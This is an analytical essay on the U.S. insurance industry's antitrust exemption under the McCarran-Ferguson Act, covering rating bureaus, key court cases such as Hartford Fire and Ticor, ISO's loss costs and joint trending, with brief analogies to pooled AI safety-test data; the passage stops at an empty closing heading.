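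The House approved the new text without debate. In the Senate, Claude Pepper objected that a state could now escape the antitrust laws by passing a law that authorized price-fixing. Joseph O'Mahoney, a supporter, replied that the antitrust laws would "come to life again" after the suspension and that no state could authorize a violation. McCarran also told Pepper that he was wrong. But Ferguson, the other sponsor, agreed with Pepper about what the clause did and defended it. He said states should be free to choose rating bureaus, and that the ban on boycotts and Congress's power to override the states would remain as safeguards. (Congress used that power in an act of 2020 to end the exemption for health insurers.) The Senate approved the text by 68 votes to 8.

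Hunter concludes that Congress wanted only a moratorium and that the conference committee turned it into a permanent exemption. Webel and Cobb read the vote as a victory for Ferguson's view. The vote can't really settle the question, because the bill's supporters had given the Senate two incompatible accounts of it. But the courts relied on the bill's wording, which favors Ferguson's view.

### States pass rating laws

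The NAIC had a model rating law ready by the day after Roosevelt signed the Act. The model let insurers set rates together through a licensed bureau, which had to offer its rates to all insurers on equal terms. Rates could not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", and no insurer could use a rate until the state's insurance commissioner approved it. An insurer that wanted to depart from the bureau's rate had to file and defend each departure. By 1951, every state had some law on property and casualty rates.

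In *Public Interest and the Commissioners'-All Industry Laws*, Brook, a Chicago insurance lawyer, gives a skeptical account of these laws from about three years after most states had passed them. Brook points out that earlier insurance laws had usually followed some abuse of the public, but the public had not demanded these. Their sponsors were the commissioners, who wanted to keep the federal government out, and an industry committee that included the companies accustomed to fixing rates together. Brook observes that a previous generation had passed laws to protect the public from those companies, which had now obtained laws to protect themselves from competition.

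Brook's case rests largely on the rule that every insurer had to file its rates, including independents that had never joined a bureau. Suppose an independent classifies shops differently from the bureau, and so charges some less and others more. It will attract mainly the shops it charges less, while the rest buy from bureau members. If it has underestimated the risk of insuring those shops, it will have few higher-paying customers to offset the loss. It is safest to file rates close to the bureau's, so prices converge even without an agreement between companies.

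California permitted and regulated rating bureaus, but it didn't require insurers to file rates or bureau members to use the bureau's figures.

NAIC maintains that the regulators imposed stricter price controls than the industry would otherwise have accepted. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Brook's objection, because a commissioner can stop a bureau from charging too much and still make it hard for a competitor to charge less.

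### The courts narrow the exemption

The courts mostly sided with insurers at first, but from 1969 the Supreme Court read "business of insurance" more narrowly. That year it ruled that a state law protecting shareholders when insurers merged was not about the business of insurance, which centers on the relationship between an insurer and its policyholders. Three later decisions set many of the exemption's modern limits.

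*St. Paul Fire & Marine Insurance Co. v. Barry* (1978) concerned the ban on boycotts. Doctors alleged that one malpractice insurer had made its policy worse and that three others had agreed not to cover them, so they could not switch. The trial court thought the ban protected only insurers blacklisted by other insurers. The Supreme Court held that it protected customers too. After *Barry*, insurers could not use the exemption to defend an agreement to refuse all business with a competitor's policyholders.

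In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), the Supreme Court excluded deals between insurers and their suppliers from the McCarran-Ferguson Act's antitrust exemption. Blue Shield of Texas had agreements with certain pharmacies that let its policyholders pay only $2 for a prescription. At other pharmacies, they paid the full price and claimed back 75% of the cost. Independent pharmacies called the agreements price-fixing. The Congressional Research Service's *Courts Narrow McCarran-Ferguson Antitrust Exemption for “Business of Insurance”* explains that the Court held that the Act exempts the business of insurance, not the business of insurers. The agreements might reduce Blue Shield's costs, but they didn't spread any policyholder's risk.

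In *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable. The Court held that the exemption didn't cover this peer review, because the policyholder had already transferred the risk by buying the policy and the committee's members were outside the insurance industry.

Under the Court's three-factor test in *Pireno*, a judge considers whether the activity spreads or transfers a policyholder's risk, whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involves only companies in the insurance industry. No single factor is decisive. An activity that fails the test isn't necessarily illegal, since the insurer can still defend it under ordinary antitrust law.

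Joint work on rates fits all three factors well. The Comptroller General concluded in 2005 that courts still tended to treat cooperative ratemaking and related work as the business of insurance. The narrowing of the exemption therefore excluded much of what insurers had tried to shelter under it, but core activities, including pooling loss data, remained largely protected. The Court also favored insurers in *Hartford Fire* (1993) by adopting a narrow definition of a boycott.

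### How much regulation was enough?

The courts were far less demanding about the second condition, that state law regulate the conduct. In a 1958 case about misleading insurance advertisements, the Supreme Court found it enough that each state had banned such advertising and given officials the power to enforce the ban. It didn't examine whether they had used that power. According to the Congressional Research Service, most later decisions have required only that a regulator have the authority to act, whether or not the regulator uses it. In 1982, a federal court in Florida required some inquiry into whether the regulation was effective, but few other courts have followed it.

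Other industries have to meet a higher standard. Under the "state action" doctrine, private companies carrying out a state's policy are exempt from federal antitrust law only if the state clearly expresses that policy and its officials actively supervise the companies. In *Ticor* (1992), a case about title insurers, the Supreme Court held that an unused power of review didn't count as active supervision. O'Mahoney had assured the Senate that this stricter doctrine would govern insurance. If he had been right, insurers would have lost their protection when a commissioner failed to supervise them.

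The NAIC believes the exemption still gives states a reason to regulate, because federal antitrust law would apply again if they stopped. But a state can satisfy the courts by keeping a law on its books, even if its commissioner lacks the staff or the will to question a bureau's figures. Customers in that state would have neither competition nor real supervision to hold prices down.

O'Mahoney came to doubt that the states had kept their side of the bargain, and in 1958 he began a Senate investigation into whether they were regulating insurance in the public interest. According to Webel and Cobb, the investigation's majority reports found state regulation inadequate and regulators unwilling or unable to bring competition to insurance rates. The regulators held their own hearings and recommended changing the model rating law to allow more competition.

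## Where did pooling turn into collusion?

The main disputes since 1945 were about insurers recommending prices or settling policy wording together, and especially about their putting pressure on companies that wouldn't go along. None was about insurers simply adding up their past losses. State officials sometimes made collusion easier by letting joint decisions take effect without examining them.

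The strength of the evidence for collusion varies a lot. A judge made detailed findings about title insurers' joint rates, but the largest case, *Hartford Fire*, settled before trial, and the accusations about coastal insurance after Hurricane Katrina rest mostly on timing. Economists and consumer advocates disagree about whether the antitrust exemption raised prices.

### Bureau rates that members had to charge

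The early bureaus came closest to ordinary price-fixing. Hunter (2009) told the Senate in *Prohibiting Price Fixing and Other Anticompetitive Conduct in the Health Insurance Industry* that bureaus once required members to charge the final rates the bureaus set, and that traces of the practice lasted into the 1990s. Patricia Danzon, an insurance economist who defended the antitrust exemption, largely agrees about the early period. Danzon (1992) writes in *The McCarran-Ferguson Act: Anticompetitive or Procompetitive?* that bureaus in the first years after 1945 "probably were effective cartelizing agencies", because they could use state rate regulation to hold insurers to bureau rates. This hurt customers whose insurers could have charged less.

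No single verdict ended the practice. Danzon credits competition, since by the 1970s insurers that sold directly to customers had grown and many states had adopted laws that left rates largely to the market. ISO also began selling its services separately, so an insurer could buy loss data without using ISO's rate filings. Hunter gives more credit to state attorneys general, who sued after liability insurance prices rose sharply in the mid-1980s. ISO stopped publishing final rates shortly after they sued.

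ISO's rates were only advisory by then, but Hunter argues that they still helped insurers raise prices together. Insurance prices move in cycles. When investment returns are good, insurers cut prices to bring in premiums they can invest. When returns fall or losses mount, they raise prices sharply, creating a "hard market". An insurer that wants to raise a $700 premium to $1,000 would normally worry that its competitors will stay at $700. If they all have the same bureau figure of $1,000, each can guess that the others will raise their prices to about that level. Hunter adds that a bureau has to set its figure high enough for its least efficient member, so the figure is higher than more efficient members need.

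### Hartford Fire and the standard liability policy

Commercial general liability insurance pays when a business, local government or nonprofit has to compensate someone it has harmed. Most American insurers sold it on a standard form that ISO had drafted in 1973. When ISO revised the form in the early 1980s, Hartford Fire Insurance wanted the new version to cover much less, and Allstate supported some of the cuts. ISO's committees rejected their proposals, and its board approved the broader version in December 1983.

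Nineteen states later alleged that the insurers then got much of what they wanted by force. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the justices took the states' account as true, because the defendants had asked for dismissal before a trial. According to that account, the defendants wanted four changes:

- The policy would cover only claims that someone made while it was in force ("claims-made"). The traditional "occurrence" policy covered accidents that happened while it was in force, however late the claim arrived.
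- A "retroactive date" would exclude incidents before a certain day.
- The policy would no longer cover sudden and accidental pollution.
- Legal costs would count toward the policy's limit. On a $1 million policy, $400,000 in legal fees would leave $600,000 for the injured person.

Suppose a company exposes someone to harmful dust in 1985, and the person falls ill and sues in 1995. Under occurrence policies, the company's 1985 insurer pays. Under claims-made policies, its 1995 insurer pays, unless the 1995 policy has a retroactive date of, say, 1990, in which case neither insurer pays.

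ISO's new program already included a claims-made form alongside the occurrence form, so an insurer that preferred the newer kind of policy could have sold it. The states objected to the defendants' efforts to limit what other insurers could sell. In March 1984 Hartford persuaded General Re, the largest American reinsurer, to get the forms changed or "derail" the program. General Re took the matter to its trade association, where a committee agreed to boycott the forms. A broker told ISO's board that no reinsurer would "break ranks". Hartford, Allstate, Aetna and CIGNA also encouraged London reinsurers to withhold cover. Most insurers need reinsurance, so few could have sold a policy that no reinsurer would cover.

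For the first time, ISO invited reinsurers to speak to its executive committee. They said they would provide no reinsurance unless ISO changed the forms. The committee then added a retroactive date to the claims-made form and excluded all pollution from both forms. It kept the occurrence form and refused to cap legal costs, so the defendants got about half of what they had asked for.

Once regulators in most states had approved the new forms, ISO stopped supplying pooled loss data and advisory rates for the 1973 form. Most members couldn't afford to keep using a form without them, so withdrawing them had much the same effect as forbidding the old form.

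Customers were already struggling with the price of insurance. Danzon reports that general liability premiums grew by more than 70% a year between 1984 and 1986, and that some groups of customers faced increases of several hundred percent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers End Antitrust Suit for $36 Million* (1994), many small local governments had to insure themselves or cut back operations.

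The alleged conspiracy probably didn't cause most of this. The insurers blamed lawsuits and costly court judgments. Danzon also blames rising claims, along with falling interest rates, and points out that malpractice insurers owned by doctors raised their prices at least as sharply, though nobody accused them of trying to overcharge their own policyholders. Danzon also defends the policy changes. For example, courts had begun to read modest limits on pollution cover as having no effect, so insurers had reason to exclude pollution altogether. But one insurer's reasons for wanting a narrower policy don't explain why other insurers should have had to sell one.

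### What counts as a boycott?

The defendants relied on the McCarran-Ferguson exemption, which doesn't protect boycotts. The Court therefore had to decide whether the reinsurers' refusals were a boycott or just hard bargaining by a group.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, explained what a boycott is through the example of Captain Charles Boycott, an English land agent in Ireland whose tenants wanted lower rents in 1880. Scalia reasoned that if the tenants had only agreed not to renew their leases until the rents came down, they would have been agreeing on the terms of a deal. But they also refused to sell Boycott food. Scalia considered this a boycott because the tenants were using unrelated transactions to get lower rents.

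Under this definition, reinsurers can jointly refuse to cover policies written on a form they dislike and keep the exemption, as long as state law regulates the conduct. They lose the exemption if they also refuse to cover an insurer's other policies until the insurer gives up the form. The Court found that the states had alleged enough of this second kind of pressure for most of their claims to go ahead. The Congressional Research Service says the Court refused to find for the states, which understates what they won.

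The other four justices also thought most of the claims should proceed but found Scalia's definition too narrow. Justice David Souter warned that reinsurers could cut off an insurer entirely for covering a risk they disliked and then argue that the transactions were related because the risk made the insurer more likely to go bankrupt.

The definition left customers with limited protection. Competing insurers could agree to sell everyone a worse policy, provided that a state regulated them and they didn't use unrelated business to enforce the agreement. Scalia acknowledged that in other industries, a joint agreement on contract terms is as illegal as a boycott.

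The defendants settled before any trial on the facts, paying $36 million without admitting guilt and accepting a five-year injunction. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), $21 million went to a new institute that trains and advises public bodies on managing risk, and $5.2 million went to a database of public bodies' risks, so the remedy for abusing one data pool included creating another. Most of the rest went on legal costs. Texas sued separately over the same kind of changes, and NAAG reports that the defendants paid $6.6 million to set up a nonprofit to support oversight of insurance, plus $2.6 million in fees and costs.

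The insurers also agreed to give up control of ISO. The Los Angeles Times reported that seven of the 11 members of its proposed board would not come from insurance companies. Critics doubted that this would make ISO independent, because its current officials had chosen the candidates and some of the seven were insurance agents or consultants. Hunter, then the insurance commissioner of Texas, asked, "What's independent about a board selected by the insurers?" By 2005, according to GAO, insurers elected only three of ISO's 14 directors, a more convincing separation than the one the critics attacked.

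### Ticor and the rates that nobody checked

Title insurance protects a property buyer or lender against defects in the record of who owns the property. Before selling a policy, the insurer searches public documents and excludes any problem it finds. Much of the customer's money therefore pays for research, and comparatively little pays for coverage of uncertain losses.

In 1985 the FTC accused six large title insurers of fixing the price of title research through rating bureaus. One settled, and the other five earned 57% of the industry's revenue, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992). The FTC did not challenge the insurers' joint rates for covering the risk that remained after the research.

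Rating bureaus were justified by their pooling of information about risk. The title insurance bureaus had the same legal form, but an FTC administrative law judge found no evidence that they pooled this information, or that any title insurer based its rates on past losses. The bureaus studied what title searches cost and how profitable they were, then set one rate for efficient and inefficient companies alike.

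That weakened the companies' claim to the insurance exemption. The FTC's *Ticor Title Insurance Company et al* (1989) explains that the exemption exists to let insurers spread risk, which is different from reducing it. The judge rejected the companies' claim, and they then relied on the state action doctrine. When the case reached the Supreme Court, the question was whether four states had actively supervised the rates.

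All four used a "negative option". The bureau filed its rates, and they took effect unless the state objected within a set period, such as 30 days. The officials did very little with this power:

| State | What the officials did |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Approved rates in 1971 and received the supporting information they had asked for in 1978. They checked the data behind an 11% increase in 1981 for accuracy, but nobody asked about the companies' expenses. |
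| Montana | Let the bureau's only major filing take effect at once, on condition that it send more profit data. The judge found no evidence that it did. |
| Connecticut | Discussed a 20% increase with the bureau in 1981, but the official in charge testified that he had no authority to question expenses he thought quite high. |
| Arizona | Never carried out the examination that the law required every five years, or a comprehensive investigation that they had announced in 1980. |

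A lower court had found each state's program sufficient because it had staff, money and legal powers. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, and held that when private companies set a price and the state can only veto it, officials must actually examine how the companies arrived at it. The Court ruled against the companies in Wisconsin and Montana and sent the claims about the other two states back to the lower court.

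The Court asked whether the price was the state's own decision, not whether the regulation was any good. It allowed officials to check samples or set a permitted rate of return. Wisconsin and Montana had themselves joined 34 other states in urging the Court not to give companies broad immunity, because they didn't want every state regulation to become an excuse for price-fixing.

Home buyers and lenders paid the uniform rates for years. The companies abandoned the bureaus between 1981 and 1985, after private plaintiffs sued for triple damages. State regulators had not stopped the uniform rates. *Ticor* doesn't protect most other insurance customers, because most courts don't require active supervision under the McCarran-Ferguson exemption.

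### The dispute over coastal insurance after Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005. On May 9, 2006, ISO's president, Frank Coyne, warned that insurers had taken on dangerous levels of risk along the coast. Three days later, Allstate announced plans to drop 120,000 home and condominium policies. State Farm announced plans to drop 39,000 policies in areas exposed to wind and raise rates there by more than 70%. Hunter told the Senate in 2007 that ISO had signaled to the market that it was time to withdraw.

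Coyne's own explanation was that population growth and rising home values had left insurers overexposed. Defending ISO more generally, Thompson told the Senate in 2006 that it had never required insurers to follow its figures. The timing proves little, because companies rarely decide in three days to drop 120,000 customers, and each insurer had its own reasons to retreat after the storms of 2005. Coyne's warning could still have reassured an insurer that its competitors would pull back too. But an insurer that acts on a public speech hasn't necessarily agreed to anything, so ordinary antitrust law might not have prohibited this conduct even without the exemption.

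Hunter's complaint about hurricane models is better documented. In March 2006 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company whose models insurers use to set rates, raised its estimate of annual hurricane losses by an average of 40% across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast. It based the new estimate on the next five years, when it expected many storms, instead of on the average since 1900. RMS said that recent science supported the change, and that it had asked insurers how many years ahead the model should cover. Thomas Knutson, one of the scientists RMS consulted, told a newspaper that the question came more from the insurance industry's needs than from the science. Five years might still have been the right choice, but customers who stood to gain from a higher estimate had helped to choose it. RMS was not a licensed advisory organization, and Hunter thought it might already be breaking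 antitrust law.

Hunter also blamed ISO for a clause that many insurers had adopted at the same time. If wind wrecked a house and a flood hit it hours later, the clause let the insurer refuse to pay even for the wind damage. Customers can't easily avoid a harsh clause by shopping around if most companies use the same wording. In 2009 the Mississippi Supreme Court ruled against an insurer that had relied on the clause.

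In a recent California lawsuit, sixty households who lost their homes in the January 2025 wildfires allege that insurers agreed, starting in about 2022, to stop covering certain homeowners in order to push them into the FAIR Plan. This is a last-resort program in which all the state's property insurers take part. Its policies cover less and typically cost more for the same amount of protection. The households also allege that the insurers agreed not to take on homeowners whom another company had dropped, and that they charged some customers more for car and life insurance unless those customers bought a FAIR Plan policy.

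The U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* in May 2026. It took no position on whether the accusations are true, but argued that such conduct would be a boycott under *Hartford Fire* because the insurers would have used car and life insurance as leverage over fire insurance. The insurers replied that the plan's alleged goal was to persuade the state to allow higher rates, and that the law protects attempts to influence government. The department answered that the refusals would have harmed homeowners even if the state had never changed its rates.

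### Did the exemption raise prices?

Danzon defends the exemption by arguing that bureaus increase the number of competitors. Estimating losses, printing rate manuals and filing with regulators cost an insurer about the same whether it has 1,000 customers or a million. A small company that can buy these services from a bureau can enter a market it couldn't afford to enter alone. The same may be true of a large company that has few customers in a particular state and line of insurance.

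To see whether bureaus worked this way or as cartels, Danzon compared what each theory predicts with data on car insurance:

| | If the bureau runs a cartel | If the bureau sells a service | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who charges the bureau's rate? | Mainly large insurers | Mainly small insurers | Large insurers were more likely to depart from it |
| How much of the market charges it? | Most | Any share | Well under half; typically under 30% for ISO's rates |
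| How do other insurers' prices compare? | Lower, as they undercut the cartel | Higher or lower | A substantial fraction were higher |

These results make it unlikely that ISO ran an effective price cartel in car insurance, but they are weaker evidence that its rates had no effect on prices. Suppose an insurer always charges 10% less than the bureau. If the bureau raises its rate from $1,000 to $1,200, the insurer's price rises from $900 to $1,080, yet it would appear in the data as departing from the bureau's rate both times. The data also come from car insurance, whereas the worst price increases of the 1980s were in commercial liability. Danzon cites one study of workers' compensation, which found no sign that bureaus had raised prices or profits, but the study had no direct data on how many insurers charged the bureau's rate.

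The politics of repeal offer a further clue. Small insurers opposed it most strongly, while the largest were the most willing to accept a narrower exemption. If large companies had been using the exemption to overcharge, they should have fought hardest to keep it. A society of corporate and public insurance buyers also opposed repeal in 1988, although it disliked ISO's claims-made policy. It said that insurers had rarely kept to the advisory rates, and that buyers used them to check whether a quote was too high. (It dropped its opposition in 1991, having concluded that the dispute was taking too much attention from other problems.)

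Hunter reads the evidence very differently. For one driver in Philadelphia, Allstate would quote up to $12,493 and another insurer $2,500. Hunter takes this gap as proof of weak competition, since competition should push prices together. Danzon regards widely varying prices as evidence against a cartel, since a cartel's members should charge about the same. They could both be right if customers are bad at comparing policies, which would let some insurers overcharge without any agreement. In that case, repealing the exemption wouldn't help customers much.

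Hunter's other main example is California, where voters used Proposition 103 to repeal insurers' exemption from state antitrust law. From 1989 to 2003, the average car insurance premium rose by 11% in California and by 52% nationally. The measure also required the state to approve rates in advance and ended rules that stopped agents from competing on price, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of antitrust law. California and New Jersey also banned joint trending in some lines of insurance for a time in the late 1980s and 1990s. State officials told GAO that too much else was changing for these bans to be a valid test.

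GAO concluded that the exemption's effects were unclear. Many of the legal experts it consulted thought joint trending was more likely to encourage collusion than to increase efficiency, but others thought it helped competition. One reason for the uncertainty is that the federal antitrust agencies had never analyzed competition in insurance as they do in other industries, which GAO attributes to the exemption.

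The case for repeal doesn't depend entirely on proof of high prices. Hunter argues that insurers could still share past losses under ordinary antitrust law, and that small companies could hire actuaries to project future losses themselves. A state could still let insurers project losses jointly if it supervised them properly. Danzon replies that the threat of lawsuits would make large insurers less willing to contribute data, which would hurt the small companies that need it most. States might also respond by controlling rates more tightly, which Danzon thinks has usually harmed competition.

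In 1994, Hunter's organization and a major insurers' association both supported a bill that would have banned joint final prices and restricted joint trending, but Congress didn't pass it. By 2007 Hunter wanted complete repeal. On the evidence available, the 1994 compromise looks like the better idea, because it would have targeted the practices that most resembled price-fixing while still allowing insurers to pool past losses.

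### The step from data to agreement

Pooling loss data played a small part in the best-documented abuses. Title insurers fixed their rates without pooling any. The early bureaus did damage by recommending a price and imposing rules that made it expensive to charge anything else. Most insurers departed from the recommended price when it was cheap to do so, as in the car insurance markets that Danzon studied.

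A shared product term is harder to judge than a shared price. Insurers need similar policies to produce comparable claims, and customers find similar policies easier to compare. The standard form of 1973 served these purposes for years. The problem arose when reinsurers threatened to withhold reinsurance in order to change the form's replacement, and when ISO stopped supplying data to insurers that might have kept the old form. The more members depend on a pool, the more easily whoever controls it can enforce a joint decision by withdrawing the service.

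Shared data can also cause harm without any agreement, if the pool's owner benefits from inaccurate figures. When patients used a doctor outside their insurer's network, the insurer typically paid about 75% of the "reasonable and customary" charge. Hunter describes a 2009 investigation by New York's attorney general, who found that most health insurers took this figure from Ingenix, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. If a doctor charged the usual $1,000 but Ingenix put the customary charge at $800, the insurer paid $600 instead of $750 and the patient paid the rest. The attorney general found that the system had understated payments in New York by 10% to 28%. The insurers agreed to set up a new system.

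A safety-data pool could go wrong in the same ways even if it never handled prices. If one developer owned the pool, it could choose tests that flattered its own models. If the members agreed on a standard test and then stopped sharing data with anyone who preferred a different one, they would be repeating what ISO allegedly did with the 1973 form. Publishing the test would carry much less risk if developers who ignored it still received the data.

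## How was shared data separated from independent pricing?

Until about 1990, ISO calculated a full recommended price for its members. It now calculates only the loss cost, and each insurer adjusts that figure for its own customers and adds its own expenses and profit.

Insurers still share much of the basis for their prices under this system, because a loss cost is partly a forecast and makes up most of the price. Legislators have disagreed about whether competitors should be allowed to make that forecast together. The change also seems to have done little to lower prices by itself. In workers' compensation, premiums showed a clear drop only in states that also stopped approving insurers' rates in advance.

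### From past claims to a price

Suppose a group of car insurers reports claims of $80 per car-year (one car insured for one year). The $80 includes paid claims and reserves, the money insurers have set aside for reported but unsettled claims. Each insurer sets its own reserves. The advisory organization checks the reports and adds them up.

The $80 is probably too low, because some claims will cost more than the insurer has reserved, and some customers haven't reported their accidents yet. Actuaries correct for this with a development factor, which they estimate from how much past years' claims grew before insurers finished paying them. If the final cost is usually 10% above the first figure, the factor is 1.10 and the estimate becomes $88.

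That $88 is the cost of accidents that have already happened. The insurers need a price for policies they haven't sold yet, and by then repairs and medical care will cost more. If the organization's actuaries expect costs to rise by 5% a year for two years, they multiply $88 by 1.1025 (1.05 × 1.05). The shared work ends with the result, $97.02, which is called the loss cost.

Insurer A expects its customers to have average claims and needs 30% of the premium for expenses and profit. The other 70% has to cover the loss cost, so A divides $97.02 by 0.70 and charges $138.60. Insurer B thinks its drivers are safer than average and expects 10% lower losses, or $87.32. But it pays its agents more and needs 35% of the premium, so it divides by 0.65 and charges $134.34.

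| Step | Result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reported losses | $80.00 | Each insurer reports its own; the organization checks and combines them |
| Development (× 1.10) | $88.00 | The organization's actuaries |
| Trend (× 1.1025) | $97.02, the loss cost | The organization's actuaries |
| Adjustment for the insurer's own customers | A: $97.02; B: $87.32 | Each insurer |
| Expenses and profit | A: $138.60; B: $134.34 | Each insurer |

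An old-style bureau would have calculated the final rate itself. If it had allowed 40% of the premium for expenses and profit, it would have divided $97.02 by 0.60 and given both insurers a rate of $161.70. At that rate, A's customer would have paid $23.10 more and B's $27.36 more. The figures are invented, and a bureau that allowed only 30% would have arrived at A's price. But no single rate could have reflected both companies' costs, and customers would have found no difference in price between the two.

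It also matters who controls the shared steps. According to Thompson, insurers had a say in ISO's loss costs until 1994, five years after ISO stopped developing final rates. During those years, competitors no longer agreed on a recommended profit, but they could still agree on the largest part of the price. ISO's own actuaries now make the estimates. Under ISO's meeting rules, insurers can advise its staff on ratemaking, but their panels cannot make decisions, and no one may discuss any company's intentions.

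### Why ISO stopped publishing final rates

Under the old system, ISO also got its recommended rates approved by state regulators. Danzon explains that in many states an insurer could then meet its own legal duties by filing a plan to use ISO's rates or to depart from them in a stated way. The easiest option for a small company was to charge what ISO recommended.

The switch to loss costs removed that option. Several states made the same change in workers' compensation. A 1993 actuarial paper, *Workers' Compensation Ratemaking*, describes private insurers reexamining the bureaus' methods because they were "compelled to independently set rates."

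The main reason for the change was probably fear of antitrust law. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service's *Limiting McCarran-Ferguson Act's Antitrust Exemption for the "Business of Insurance"* reported that the main advisory organizations had all stopped publishing full rates by the early 1990s because of antitrust concerns. State attorneys general were then suing ISO and leading insurers in the *Hartford Fire* case, and Congress was considering repeal of the exemption. Thompson described the switch to the Senate as one of several steps by which ISO became independent and did not mention the lawsuits.

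ISO did not satisfy its critics. In November 1991, the House Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would have banned "price-fixing" by insurers without defining the term. Danzon reports that the committee left out a list of protected activities, including joint trending, that some large insurers had spent months negotiating.

Insurers still rely heavily on shared loss costs. In Colorado, every workers' compensation insurer starts from the loss costs that NCCI publishes and adds its own expenses, according to the state insurance regulator's *Workers' Compensation Insurance Loss Cost Average Continues Decreasing for 53.5% Cumulative Reduction*.

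Some insurers have also made the last steps nearly automatic. In the car example, A could tell the state that it will always charge 1.43 times the loss cost, and B that it will always charge 1.38 times. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) lists new ISO loss costs for commercial vehicles in Alaska, Arizona, North Carolina and Pennsylvania whose effective dates apply only to insurers that have filed adjustments of this kind. Each insurer chose its own multiplier, but its price then changes whenever ISO's figure does, until someone at the company intervenes.

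Automatic adjustments can have a large effect. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported in April that ISO had filed a 25% cut in its loss costs for commercial inland marine insurance, which covers things such as goods in transit, in 39 states and the District of Columbia. An insurer with an automatic adjustment would reduce a $1,000 premium to $750 without making a new decision. A 25% increase would reach customers in the same way.

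### Is a forecast still data?

Critics of loss costs object that ISO should have stopped earlier in the calculation, because the development and trend factors are estimates. In the example, only the $80 is a record of what insurers paid or set aside. If the organization's actuaries expected costs to rise by 8% a year instead of 5%, the loss cost would be $102.64. Company A would charge $146.63 and Company B $142.12. Both prices would be 5.8% higher, even though the companies had never discussed them.

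Some critics have wanted to ban joint development as well as joint trending. Danzon mentions proposals that would have stopped insurers from pooling estimates of unreported accidents. Trending seems the more serious problem. A development factor concerns past accidents, and later payments will show whether it was right. A trend factor is an estimate of how much competitors' costs will rise, which is what an insurer would most like to know before raising its own price.

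Some of the people GAO interviewed worried that a dominant forecaster could also lead to inaccurate prices and discourage innovation. If twenty insurers make their own forecasts, some will be too high and others too low, and customers can move to the cheaper companies. But insurers that all use the same forecast will share its errors. GAO found in 2005 that insurers supplying data to ISO had 35% of the personal insurance market and 60% to 65% of the commercial market.

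ISO and its defenders reply that small insurers can't make these forecasts alone. Commercial general liability insurance has more than 1,100 classes of business, from hardware stores to coal mines, and even ISO often has to combine several years of national data to estimate the costs of one class. Thompson points out that actuaries need trend factors to combine those years, because they have to restate 2002 claims at 2004 costs before adding them to 2004 claims. A complete ban on joint trending would therefore make it harder to pool even past losses.

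Thompson also argues that trending takes far more work than applying an inflation forecast to last year's claims. Actuaries must examine how often claims occur and how large they are, and allow for changes in deductibles, policy limits and people's willingness to sue. ISO does thousands of these reviews each year. In 2005, it spent more than $11 million producing its loss costs, rules and policy forms for general liability alone. A typical insurer with $50 million in general liability premiums paid ISO about $75,000 for them. At the industry's 2004 profit margin of 9.1%, the highest in five years, that insurer would have earned about $4.6 million, less than half of what ISO spent.

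The comparison exaggerates what a small insurer would have to spend without joint trending, because the insurer could still buy the pooled past data and standard forms and would need to pay only for its own forecast. But Lawrence Sullivan, an antitrust scholar whom ISO hired for a 1996 hearing in California, thought even the cost of a forecast could be "cripplingly high" for individual companies. He expected a ban on joint trending to produce "somewhat more widely scattered and perhaps less expert predictions" and to drive some small insurers out of the market. Danzon adds that companies without their own forecast might copy the prices of large competitors, which would do little to increase competition.

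One compromise would have let only very small insurers project loss trends together. Danzon considers this unworkable because insurers can't know in advance whether their combined market share will stay below the limit. It also wouldn't help a large company with few customers in a particular state. ISO's present practice of selling the detailed statistics behind its loss costs is more promising, because an insurer that distrusts the forecast can make its own. This helps only companies with their own actuaries, but those are likely to be the larger ones, whose prices matter most to the market.

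AI developers would face a similar choice. A pool could report only how often last year's models failed a test, or it could also predict what next year's models will be able to do. The prediction would help developers plan their safeguards, but if they made it together, each would learn something about what the others expect to release.

### Where California and Congress drew the line

Until California voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988, the state's insurers set their own rates without needing approval, according to the California Supreme Court's *State Farm v. Garamendi*.

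Section 1861.03 of the California Insurance Code, the part of the measure that ended insurers' antitrust exemption, makes an exception for agreements to share historical data on paid claims and on reserves for reported claims, as long as the state's insurance commissioner receives the data at the same time. In the car example, this exception covers only the $80. Under Section 1861.05, the commissioner may not consider how competitive the market is when deciding whether to approve a rate.

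California's ban on joint trending was temporary. By 2005, GAO listed joint trending by rating organizations among the activities exempt from the state's antitrust law. In the example, insurers could then share the whole calculation up to $97.02.

Congress had to make the same choice for health insurers. The U.S. Congress's *Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act of 2020*, which became law in January 2021, ended their exemption from federal antitrust law but preserved it for agreements to do four things:

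- collect, compile or distribute historical loss data
- determine a "loss development factor" for those data
- perform actuarial services, if the agreement "does not involve a restraint of trade"
- develop standard policy forms, if nobody agrees to use them or requires others to

The Act defines historical loss data as information about claims that insurers have paid, or about reserves they hold for reported claims. A loss development factor adjusts those reserves to the amount insurers will eventually pay. The definition mentions only reported claims, so it seems to leave out accidents not yet reported. The definition therefore covers most, but perhaps not all, of the step from $80 to $88.

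The list doesn't mention trending. Health insurers that wanted to trend together would have to call it an actuarial service, which the 2020 Act protects only if it doesn't restrain trade. An agreement that doesn't restrain trade needs no protection anyway. The Congressional Research Service had criticized the same condition in earlier bills, calling it at best a "semi-safe" harbor. Those bills also applied the condition to sharing past data. The 2020 Act applies it only to actuarial services, so insurers can be more confident about pooling their records than about forecasting together.

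The four activities must also meet the McCarran-Ferguson Act's old conditions, including state regulation and the ban on boycotts. State regulators, represented by the NAIC, opposed the new law because they thought state rules already protected customers and feared the law would raise costs.

The Act is a useful model for wording a safe harbor, but it doesn't show that insurers can manage without joint trending. The Insurance Antitrust Handbook's *Ratemaking and Rate Related Practices* notes that health insurers already cooperated much less, and usually only to collect past data. Congress excluded property and casualty insurance, where small companies depend most on ISO's forecasts, so ISO's loss costs kept their exemption.

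### Did loss costs lower prices?

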